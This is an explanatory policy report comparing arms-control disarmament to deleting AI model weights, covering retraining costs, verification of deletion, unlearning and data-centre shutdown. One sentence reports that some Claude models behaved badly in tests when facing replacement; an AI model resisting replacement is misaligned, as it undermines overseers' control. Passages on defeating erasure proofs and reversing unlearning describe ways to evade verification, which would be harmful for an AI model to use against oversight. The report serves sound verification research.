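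| Enrichment capped at 3.67 per cent | Iran reached 4.5 per cent in July 2019, 20 per cent in January 2021 and 60 per cent in April 2021 |
| Surplus centrifuges stored under seal | Iran began installing more advanced machines at Natanz, including a type it had put in storage |
| Fordow centrifuges left without uranium | Enrichment resumed in November 2019 |
| Heavy water stock held to 130 tonnes | Iran slightly exceeded the limit in November 2019 |

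The uranium that went to Russia never came back, but Iran had kept the means to replace it. By February 2020, eight months after crossing the deal's limit, it had about a tonne of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb if enriched further. By June 2025 its stock weighed nearly as much as what it had shipped away, and 440 kilograms of it was enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Exporting the stockpile had lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb, much as the deal's designers intended, but only because so many centrifuges were in storage while Iran observed the deal.

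Storing the centrifuges under seal protected the other parties least, because a seal does not stop the owner from using them. Fordow was even easier to restart, because its centrifuges were already installed and needed only gas.

Only the calandria stayed out of use, and even this is weaker evidence than it appears, because the main reason may be that Iran did not need to restore it. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in January 2019 that Iran had secretly bought spare tubes of the kind it had filled with concrete. He presented this as insurance against the other side breaking its word. As far as outsiders know, Iran never used the tubes to restore the old design. It already had a faster route to bomb material through enrichment and was still working with foreign partners on the new reactor.

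Spoehr, a retired American general, argued that the deal had let Iran keep too much. He thought a final agreement should require the destruction or removal of all enrichment equipment and never let restrictions expire, whereas this one relaxed some after 10 years and others after 15. Destroying the surplus centrifuges would have slowed Iran's return. But Iran had refused for a decade to give up enrichment, and it might have rejected the whole deal if giving it up had been a condition.

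The breakdown also let Iran's engineers learn to build and run better centrifuges, knowledge that no later agreement could take away. By 2022 Western officials doubted that a return to the old limits would restore the full one-year delay, because Iran could reinstall more efficient machines than it had in 2015.

### How unequal the risks were

Ukraine fits the usual account best. It gave up the warheads permanently in return for a promise that one of the signatories later broke. The difference between the two sides was smaller in Iran's case, because most of Iran's steps were also reversible. The United States could restore sanctions faster than Iran could rebuild its uranium stock, but Iran chose to wait for the first year after the US withdrawal. Once it decided to act, it exceeded the uranium limit in less than two months.

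Some of the benefits that states received in return were also permanent. Ukraine used the reactor fuel. Iran regained access to tens of billions of dollars in frozen funds, and the money it spent before the sanctions returned could not be taken back. Its national airline kept the three Airbus aircraft it had received by the time the United States left the agreement, but did not get the other 97 it had ordered.

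The 2015 Iran nuclear deal gave the other parties a protection that Iran lacked. If one of them complained of a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. Iran could respond to a broken promise only by reducing its own compliance, and it had no way to make the United States resume trade.

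There is some evidence that such experiences make later bargains harder. When Iran and the United States tried to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that no future president would leave again. The Biden administration said it could not give one. Iran reportedly also wanted to store its advanced centrifuges at home rather than destroy them, so it could restart quickly if the United States left. In December 2024 Ukraine's foreign ministry called the Budapest Memorandum a monument to short-sightedness and said it would accept nothing less than full NATO membership. North Korean officials have often cited Libya, whose leader Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 and was overthrown with NATO's help in 2011.

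But states also say such things to get better terms, and North Korea's behaviour in 2018 is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the argument. Two weeks after the United States left the Iran deal, North Korea blew up tunnels at its nuclear test site. Its leader, Kim Jong Un, met Trump in June and offered in February 2019 to dismantle Yongbyon in return for relief from most sanctions. The Americans thought he was offering too little for that much relief, so the talks failed over the terms, though distrust may have made both sides ask for more.

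Other causes explain much of what happened in all three countries. Russia invaded Ukraine for reasons unrelated to whether the warhead transfers or the security assurances came first. North Korea was probably never willing to give up every weapon. Trump objected to the Iran deal's expiry dates and its lack of limits on Iranian missiles, which a different order of steps would not have changed. Iran's largest increases in enrichment followed the killing of a leading nuclear scientist in November 2020 and sabotage at Natanz in April 2021, as well as the sanctions. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of who went first from the effect of the hostility that made the order matter.

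### What the attempted remedies achieved

Equal percentage cuts require both sides to have similar things to destroy. They could not have helped in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, or with Iran, whose partners were offering trade rather than weapons cuts of their own. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty if one country were far ahead in computing capacity, since equal percentage cuts would preserve its lead.

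Breaking a bargain into smaller, simultaneous steps limits what each side can lose, but it also creates more occasions to disagree. This approach worked for Ukraine because the instalments could be counted and both governments wanted what they were getting. The agreements with North Korea used the same idea, called "action for action", but left too much unclear about verification. When Washington asked for more before doing its part, North Korea could reasonably say that the terms had changed, while Washington could say that an unverified declaration was worth little.

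Third-party custody has worked best when the material leaves the country, as Syria's chemicals and Iran's uranium did. The custodian must also be acceptable to the state giving something up. Russia was tolerable to Iran in 2015 but proved a very bad custodian for Ukraine. Neither bargain had a comparable custodian holding something from the other side, such as money that Iran would receive if the United States left without cause.

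**Payment on completion** got the fastest results. Iran dismantled most of its enrichment capacity in three months because it would receive nothing until inspectors confirmed it had finished. This method protects the paying side only until it pays, and afterwards gives no protection to the side that destroyed something. A 2014 interim agreement with Iran came closer to balancing the risks. Iran received $4.2 billion of its frozen money in instalments over six months, two of which depended on inspectors confirming that it had diluted part of its more highly enriched uranium. Iran kept each payment whatever happened next, and the other governments kept the benefit of each dilution for as long as it would take Iran to enrich the material again.

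## How quickly a deleted AI model becomes cheap to retrain

A company that deletes an AI model is in much the same position as Iran after it shipped its uranium abroad but kept its centrifuges. Deletion removes only the result of one training run. The company still has the training method, data, staff and chips, so it can train the model again. The new model would have different weights but could do the same things.

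Retraining also gets cheaper as methods improve. If the original training cost C, and the computation needed falls by a factor of g each year, retraining after t years costs

C/g^t.

With g = 3, retraining the model costs a third as much after one year and a ninth as much after two. The formula assumes that g and the price of computation stay constant. Published estimates of g range from about 3 to 60. At g = 60, retraining after two years would cost 1/3,600 as much.

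### Three estimates of g

The lowest of the three comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text, then fitted equations to separate the effect of larger models from that of better methods. The computation needed for a given score halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8, usually rounded to 3. Their 95 per cent confidence interval, 5 to 14 months, gives a g between 1.8 and 5.3. The estimate covers pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, but not post-training, in which developers teach it to follow instructions or reason through problems.

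Developers now mostly compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. The best models soon answer nearly everything on a benchmark correctly, so no single one can track progress for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper from the research institute Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models into one scale of capability. They assumed that

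capability = k × ln(training computation) + b,

where k is how much extra capability more computation buys and b is the quality of the methods and data.

Measuring k requires models of different sizes trained in the same way. Only three such families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama. On average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so g was e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Using k from each family separately, g was 5 and 4 for the two older families and 20 for the newest. Including the statistical error in each estimate, g ranges from 1, which means no progress, to 50.

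The highest estimate is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The paper uses a simpler method. For each of a series of capability levels, it finds the models that reached that level with less computation than any before them, then fits a line through those models to see how fast the minimum fell. Between 2023 and 2025, the minimum fell 16-fold a year on the median line and nearly 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

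The individual lines ranged from a factor of 2 a year to about 30,000, so a few unusual models can distort the result. MIRI's overall estimate is a factor of 20 a year, and it gives an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap comes from what each study counts. MIRI includes gains from post-training, which have been large since developers began training models to reason step by step. MIRI also measures catch-up progress, meaning how quickly anyone can reach a capability that somebody has already reached. Most earlier work tried to measure how much the leading developers gain from better methods at a given scale. Catch-up can be faster because followers know the goal is possible, may know how the leader reached it, and can train on text the leader's model generated.

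Retraining a deleted model is a form of catch-up, so MIRI measured the right thing in principle, but its figure is probably too high for this purpose. Newer developers increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks, and test questions leak into the training data. Reasoning models also do better partly by working longer on each question, which moves some of the computation from training to use. MIRI checked its result against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one, which came 7.5 months later, outperformed the older one with about a tenth of the training computation, but it cost more to run because its answers were much longer.

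The disagreement is smaller than the gap between 3× and 60× suggests. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic who thought the method unreliable still predicted that the minimum computation needed to reach one benchmark score would fall about 13-fold in a year. MIRI had predicted a 20-fold fall. The critic added that such scores overstate real catch-up.

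Two other estimates are near the low end. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed a factor of about 4 a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate of 3.2 a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 6.8, based on the price of running open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author also worked on the 2024 study, guesses 10, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". A planner would be unwise to assume less than 3 while research continues as it does now, and has no good reason to rule out 20.

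### What the rates would mean

Suppose a company deletes two models, one that cost $100 million to train and one that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The table shows how quickly each becomes easier to replace.

| g | Basis | $100 million model after one year | After two years | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to fall below 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | $33 million | $11 million | 5.7 years |
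| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | $17 million | $2.8 million | 3.5 years |
| 16 | MIRI, median | $6.3 million | $390,000 | 2.2 years |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | $1.7 million | $28,000 | 1.5 years |

The longer time estimates are the least certain, because nobody knows whether a rate measured over two or three years would last for another five. Any given capability must also require some minimum amount of computation, and g would have to fall as developers approached that minimum.

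The second model is about as large as any whose size outsiders have tried to estimate. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, training the model would occupy 500,000 H100s for a month. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only 1,000 for the same time. Inspectors are much more likely to miss a data centre that small. *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore warns that any legal limit on training computation has to keep falling. If progress continued long enough, a single consumer graphics chip might be able to train a dangerous model, and such limits would no longer work.

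The fall in cost matters less to a government that leaves an agreement, which could easily afford the original $100 million. Its main constraints would be its supply of chips and the months a large run takes. Cheaper retraining matters more to smaller states, companies, and anyone trying to train a model in secret while the agreement is still in force.

### Cheaper chips

Falling hardware prices reduce the cost further, since g measures only the computation needed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an Epoch estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run figure at about 1.5. At g = 3, the $100 million model would cost between about $5 million and $6.6 million to retrain after two years, instead of $11 million.

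An agreement could stop this effect more easily. If states limited chip production, prices might stay level or rise. Prices would matter little to a government that already owned enough chips, but better training methods would still let it do more with them.

### The case of GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 32 of Google's AI chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. By January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could train a model that scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests in about three hours for $73, according to a note reproduced by Willison (2026). The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, including the savings from cheaper hardware.

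In 2024 Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 in 24 hours for $672, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. He used eight H100s both then and in 2026, so comparing the two runs helps to separate the effect of better methods from that of better hardware. The time fell about eightfold in roughly a year and a half, or nearly fourfold a year. The comparison is approximate, since the two runs may not have aimed at exactly the same score.

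GPT-2 is a favourable case for cheap retraining in some ways. Its design is public, and volunteers have worked hard on speeding up this particular task. Because the model was never deleted, they could also compare their results with the original. On the other hand, they cut the cost to less than the price of a pair of shoes with what was, by industry standards, a hobby project.

The computation needed to match an existing model has fallen faster in recent comparisons, but the size of the fall depends heavily on which model the comparison starts from. Estimates collected by Epoch AI put the computation used to train Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released less than seven months later, in January 2026, scored slightly higher on Epoch's capability index with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 86 times less. But OpenAI's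 GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, scored higher than both with perhaps an eighth of Grok 4's computation. Researchers had not improved their methods eightfold in a month, so Grok 4 was probably an inefficient model. Epoch also labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

### Whether progress would continue under an agreement

All these rates come from a period when researchers shared many of their methods, companies competed and computing capacity grew every year. An agreement that changed those conditions would probably reduce g, but nobody knows by how much.

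*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that limits on computation would slow progress. By earlier estimates, better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues replaced improvements in small modern models with older methods and measured how much more computation the models then needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from other studies that the rest added less than another tenfold.

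Most of the rest seems to come from changes that help more as models get larger. The main one was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use. In the tests, the transformer's advantage grew from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, according to Epoch AI's summary. This switch and a better balance between model size and data explain 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

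If they are right, a cap on the size of training runs would also hold back much of the gain in efficiency. A developer retraining a model deleted today would already be using the transformer and the better balance, so it could not gain from adopting them again. But the experiments used tiny models, and the conclusion about large ones depends on extending the trend across about five powers of ten. Epoch AI also thinks much of the measured progress came from better training data, noting that models improved over the past year without much growth in training computation. Such a cap might do little to stop people from preparing better data.

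Researchers also need computation to test new ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes, partly to keep its model simple, that computation is the main constraint on improving methods, so slower growth in computing capacity also slows that improvement. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) tested this idea on a catalogue of past innovations by counting how many of them researchers could have developed under various limits on computation. It concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

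The catalogue is better evidence about small inventions than about whether they would have helped in large models. But it suggests that an agreement meant to make g much lower would have to restrict research itself, as some proposals do. AI could raise g if it took over more of the research before the restrictions began.

If research stopped completely, g would fall only to 1, and retraining would still cost C. The cost would rise above C only if the developer lost something besides the model, such as its staff. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) suggests that this loss could be large. It finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the computation they need for the same capability, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold over the period it studied. A company that deleted its model but kept its team could probably retrain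 cheaply, while a newcomer might need dozens of times as much computation.

### The rising cost of the best models

The most advanced models are getting more expensive to train, even as the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computation used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, while *From AGI to ASI* gives about fourfold. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation each year, fourfold growth raises the cost of a leading model about 2.7-fold a year. Two years after a leading model is trained for $100 million, a new leading model would cost about $700 million, while the old one could be retrained for $11 million or less.

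How much deleting a model helps the other parties depends on who else has stopped developing AI. If every developer stopped at the same time, the deleted model would still be among the best in the world, and a state that left could regain the lead by retraining it, at a cost that falls over time. If developers outside the agreement had carried on, the deleted model would be out of date, and the state would have to pay more to catch up with them, although it could copy their methods.

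### Learning from another model

Developers can often avoid much of the computation needed for training through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capability with 3 per cent of the training computation, according to Epoch AI. The 3 per cent excludes the computation used to train the larger model, because that model already existed.

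Distillation requires a larger model or a record of its outputs. Even if every copy of a model were deleted, a large collection of its answers could still be used to train another. An agreement that requires developers to delete weights should therefore cover these collections too. They may be harder to identify than the weights, because they are ordinary text and former customers may have kept some.

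This is another reason to doubt that MIRI's higher rates would apply after a thorough deletion. MIRI deliberately counts distilled models, reasonably expecting that existing models will normally help to train new ones. Ho and colleagues try to exclude distilled models from their estimate of 6, but they cannot do so reliably because developers often do not disclose whether they used distillation. Adding the known cases back changed their results little.

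### Copies that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. If a company deletes its model but an open-weight model is just as capable, the capability is still available and nobody has to pay for retraining. If only a few companies delete their models, they can therefore remove at most the capabilities that the best open models lack.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day since January, it found the last date on which no closed model was clearly better than that day's best open model. The average lag rises to six months if the open model has to score higher outright, rather than come within the margin of error. By the four-month estimate, if the leading companies had deleted everything that spring, the public could still have downloaded models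 about as good as the best of the previous winter.

The real lag is probably longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot prepare for, and closed developers do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. For skill at cyberattacks, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

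Open models can already do some of what an agreement might want to prevent. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. AISI describes the risk from publishing dangerous models as "persistent and irreversible", because the developer cannot recall copies already published. Private copies of a deleted model raise the same problem, and it is hard to prove that none remain.

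The lag might change after a deletion. Open developers may depend partly on distilling closed models, so they might advance more slowly once those were gone. Even if open developers stopped too, the best model already published would remain available indefinitely, and deletion could remove only the capabilities beyond it. This favours deleting a model before an open one that anyone can download catches up, which may already have happened six months after training.

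## Whether deletion of model weights can be verified

A state that secretly kept a copy of a deleted model would not have to retrain it. To rule this out, inspectors would have to confirm that the weights are gone from the declared storage devices and that no other device holds a copy. Engineers have good methods for the first task, including experimental ones meant to work even if the owner is dishonest, but nobody has a reliable method for the second. Inspectors in Syria had a similar difficulty with undeclared chemical weapons.

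### Wiping a drive

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), from NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines sanitisation as making access to data "infeasible for a given level of effort". Like irreversibility in disarmament, sanitisation is a matter of how much effort it would take to reverse. The July 2025 draft of the guidelines (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) describes three methods.

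| Method | What the owner does | What it protects against | Whether the drive still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites every location a user can reach | Simple recovery through the drive's normal connection | Yes |
| Purge | Uses special erase commands, a strong magnet or deletion of the encryption key | Recovery in an advanced laboratory | Often |
| Destroy | Burns, melts or dissolves the drive | Recovery in an advanced laboratory | No |

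Overwriting works poorly on flash drives, which have spare cells that a user cannot reach. For example, a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage might offer its user only 900. Built-in erase commands reach more of the drive, but the user has to trust that the manufacturer implemented them properly. If the weights are encrypted, deleting the key is quick and leaves only scrambled data. But this would be a poor choice for a treaty, because a typical key is 32 bytes long and an official could copy it onto a slip of paper first.

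Destroying the drives would be the most convincing method, and drives are cheap compared with the accelerators around them. Inspectors could watch crews burn the drives, much as they watched crews destroy missiles. A computer's working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so inspectors could clear most of the data from a declared machine without any new technology.

Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an organisation knows where its data are and wants to get rid of them. Inspectors would have to allow for an owner who wants to keep a copy.

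### Proofs of secure erasure

Sometimes the owner will want to keep the drives, or inspectors will need to empty a data centre repeatedly while it stays in use. For these cases, computer scientists have developed proofs of secure erasure. The inspector sends a device enough random data to fill its memory, then asks for the data back. Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that returns all of it had no room for anything else. Under the definition in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019), the inspector and device must at some moment hold the same data, which must be as large as the device's writable memory.

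Sending that much data is slow, so some newer methods send only a short starting value, from which the device calculates the rest. It fills each memory location n with a label

L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ)),

where H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short, unpredictable number, and p₁ to pₖ are locations whose labels the device has already calculated. The inspector then asks for labels at random and allows very little time for each answer. A device that had discarded some labels to make room for something else would have to recalculate them, and would answer too late.

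The proof depends on knowing how much memory the device has, because a hidden chip would escape the test. A device can also easily defeat these proofs if another machine can do the work for it, as Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) note in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*. Most earlier methods therefore assumed that the device was completely cut off. Bursuc and colleagues designed three that work as long as any connection to a helper is slow.

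Researchers have mostly tested such proofs on very small devices. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested seven methods on three microcontrollers, the largest of which had 440 kilobytes of memory. The methods were practical, although slow devices could take several seconds. They were designed to remove malicious software, not to prevent laboratory recovery of old data. A rack of AI servers can hold about 500 terabytes, roughly a billion times as much as the largest device tested.

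*Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey for the company Amodo Design, gives the first figures for AI hardware, from experiments on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. The server's main processor could calculate 40.9 million hashes a second, so a cheat with one millisecond to answer could calculate 40,900. The method therefore used only labels that would take at least 65,536 hashes to recalculate. Scaled up, the measurements suggest that filling the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes.

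Adding the tray's disks would raise this to more than 24 hours. The test drive was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 170 over a full terabyte. These results are early. The post corrects an earlier version that omitted part of the security requirement, and it does not say how long the questioning stage would take.

A one-millisecond limit does not by itself rule out a helper machine. In that time, a signal can travel through optical fibre to a machine about 100 kilometres away and back, and a neighbouring machine could answer far sooner. Inspectors would have to watch or cut the outside cables and wipe every connected machine at once. Otherwise, the owner could move the weights from one machine to the next ahead of the test.

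### How small a copy is

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It would fit on the single drive that samdorey filled. A data-centre link of 400 gigabits a second could send it elsewhere in 20 seconds, and an ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second in a little over two hours.

A hidden copy of a model's weights is harder to find than a hidden missile or chemical weapon, because a copied file leaves no trace in the place where someone hides the drive. An SS-20 missile was about 16 metres long, weighed more than 30 tonnes and needed a special truck. A tonne of sarin fills nearly a cubic metre, has to stay in sealed containers, and can leave traces that a laboratory may detect years later.

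Copies of a model also differ from weapons in what a state gains by hiding one. If the Soviet Union had hidden one of its 654 SS-20s, it would have kept one missile, whereas a state that hides one copy of a model keeps the whole model and can make more copies. Deleting copies in stages therefore achieves little until the last one is gone. In Lockwood and Thomas's game-theoretic model, the players never take a last step of that kind.

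Inspectors cannot account for copies of model weights the way they accounted for South Africa's uranium, because copying uses up nothing they could measure. Even an honest government might be wrong about how many copies exist, since a contractor may have kept a backup or a foreign spy may have stolen a copy.

A proof of erasure also wouldn't cover the part of memory that holds the operating system and drivers, which can't be wiped. Samdorey hopes to get this part below about one gigabyte, but if every tray in a large data centre kept that much, around a thousand trays could together store a one-terabyte model.

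A hidden copy is useful only if someone runs it. Eight H200 GPUs, which fit in one server, have enough memory for a terabyte of weights. Serving millions of people would take many more. Inspectors who tracked large data centres could therefore make it hard to use a hidden model widely, but a small team could still run it.

### Evidence that makes a hidden copy less likely

Confidence that model weights have been deleted would have to come from several kinds of evidence, and the most useful kind is collected from before the model exists. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose fitting taps to every data cable that enters or leaves a data centre. The taps would record hashes of the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the hashes. A separate gateway would block attempts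 to hide information in the timing or format of messages. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few engineers' work for a few months.

This would produce something like a custody record for everything that passed through the cables. It would not cover a drive that an employee carried out of the building, so guards and cameras would be needed for that. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore combines memory wiping with physical monitoring and cutting the data centre off from outside networks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes keeping weights inside a highly secure data centre and monitoring the building closely as promising, although the aim there is to oversee how a model is used.

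None of these records can show what happened before monitoring began. A company that trained its model a year before the agreement may already have copied it to several data centres. Its access logs would help inspectors find those copies, but the company controls the logs and could have altered them.

People who worked on the model may know about copies missing from the records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that whistleblower programmes and interviews will be effective for verifying a wide range of claims. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They say the value of whistleblowers depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal those accomplices are, and the value of interviews depends on how well people can lie.

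Baker and colleagues considered violations that use thousands of AI chips for months and would involve many staff. One person with the right access might be able to hide a copy of the weights, so someone is much less likely to report it. National intelligence agencies might still find the copy, but a government that relied on secret sources could have trouble convincing others.

### Court-style orders to delete models

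Governments have already ordered companies to delete models, though for reasons unrelated to arms control. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, has required this of companies it accused of collecting or using data improperly, to stop them from profiting from the data through an algorithm built on it. According to *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), a review of the practice by the American law firm Mintz, the FTC first did so in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, which had taken data from Facebook users.

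Everalbum ran a photo storage app and had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, announced in January 2021, gave it 90 days to destroy any model developed even partly from those pictures. The company had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury and submit a sworn compliance report a year later. FTC staff could demand records and further reports within ten days, interview any employee who agreed, and pose as customers. The order was to last at least 20 years.

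The FTC's settlement with Everalbum required no technical proof of erasure, and it let the company keep anything that another law or a court required it to preserve, if it disclosed doing so. Everalbum, by then called Paravision, reported in January 2022 that it had deleted the models. The report is evidence only that the company made that claim under oath, though Mintz takes it as showing that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. The FTC had agreed to publish the report at the request of the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*.

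Later orders applied to the weight-loss company WW and its app Kurbo, the education company Edmodo, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The FTC may now be less interested in ordering deletion. Law360 reports that a settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match did not require it. On the day the settlement was released, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that a remedy has to "actually solve the problem".

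The orders work, as far as they do, because the company and its officers are subject to American courts. An executive who lies in a sworn statement risks prison, and keeping one old facial recognition model is rarely worth that risk. A government that hides a copy of its best AI model has far more to gain and faces no court with similar power over it. Everalbum could also train a replacement with customers' consent, so the order was not meant to remove the capability itself.

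### Promises to keep retired models

At least one leading developer has committed to keeping the weights of its released models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It wanted to be able to make old models available again, because some users value particular models and researchers may want to study them. Anthropic also reported that some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, and it took seriously the possibility that models have interests of their own.

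An agreement that required deletion would have to override this promise, at least for the models it covered. The argument about research also applies to the agreement itself, because a model's weights are the best evidence of what the model could do. Inspectors might therefore want to test the model thoroughly before anyone deleted it, in line with Kelley's advice from South Africa.

A sealed archive of weights would satisfy both sides for a while, but it would have the same weakness as Iran's sealed centrifuges. A state that left the agreement could break the seal and run the models the same day.

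### Removing one capability

Developers can also try to remove a dangerous ability from a model and keep the rest, a process called unlearning. For example, they might train the model further so that it fails at questions about biological weapons but still writes software. In arms control terms this is conversion, and the question is how easily an owner can reverse it.

The unlearning methods tested so far have usually been easy to reverse. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on others that nobody could infer from the ones in the retraining. The models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy, so most of the information had still been in the weights. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations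 of LLM Capabilities*, Che and colleagues (2025) undid leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of further training, which is very little work.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data lasts longer than removing the knowledge from a trained model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats before training their models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. But they were small, at 6.9 billion parameters, and could still use the missing information if someone included it in the prompt. The method also requires training a new model, so it cannot repair an existing one.

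An inspector who only asks a model questions cannot tell whether it has lost an ability or merely stopped showing it. Trying to retrain the ability, as these researchers did, is a much better test. Even if retraining doesn't restore the ability, the owner could have kept a copy of the model from before the change.

### What deletion could still contribute

If even one copy of the weights survives, a state that leaves the agreement can use the model again without finding chips and spending months on retraining. A cautious rival would probably plan for this, so deletion that nobody can fully verify gives the other parties less security than the retraining time suggests.

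Deletion is also weak evidence of good intentions if a cheat could do it without losing anything. It is stronger evidence when the owner must also give up something visible. A company that withdraws a popular model loses its customers' payments whether or not it has hidden a copy. A government that admits inspectors to its data centres takes a risk that a cheat would rather avoid.

Deleting model weights is most clearly useful when the owner is honest. Every extra copy gives a thief or a careless employee another chance to release the model, so deleting unneeded copies reduces that risk even if no one can prove that every copy is gone. For models trained before monitoring began, negotiators should assume that a copy may survive and focus on the chips needed to run it. They can rely more on deletion for later models if inspectors have tracked the weights since training began.

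## Destroying accelerators, or closing and repurposing data centres

A hidden copy of a model is of little use to a state that has no accelerators to run it on. Accelerators are also easier to control than weights, because somebody has to build, ship, power and cool them. An agreement could take a large cluster out of use by having its owner switch it off under seal, move the chips elsewhere, use the building for other computing, or destroy the chips. A state that later left the agreement might need days to restart a sealed cluster and years to replace destroyed chips.

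### What each act leaves behind

No state has done any of this under a treaty, so the times below are rough estimates based on commercial practice.

| Act | What remains | Time to undo it | Main cost of undoing it | How inspectors could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching the cluster off under seal | Everything | Probably days or weeks | Checks and repairs | Seals, cameras and electricity use |
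| Moving the chips to a store | The chips and an empty building | Weeks to about three months | Transport and installation | Serial numbers at both ends |
| Turning the building to other computing | The building and its power connection | About five months to refit it, or almost no time if the chips stayed | Refitting, plus new chips if the old ones are gone | Visits to see what is installed and running |
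| Destroying the chips | The building, its power connection and the staff | About six months if chips are on sale, two to five years if new factory capacity is needed | About $31,000 for each H100 | Watching the destruction and checking serial numbers |

Sealing is the easiest act to confirm. xAI's first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, needs about 300 megawatts to run, so a restart would show up in its electricity use. But sealing gives the other parties the least protection after an exit, because a state can restart idle equipment, as Iran did with its centrifuges at Fordow.

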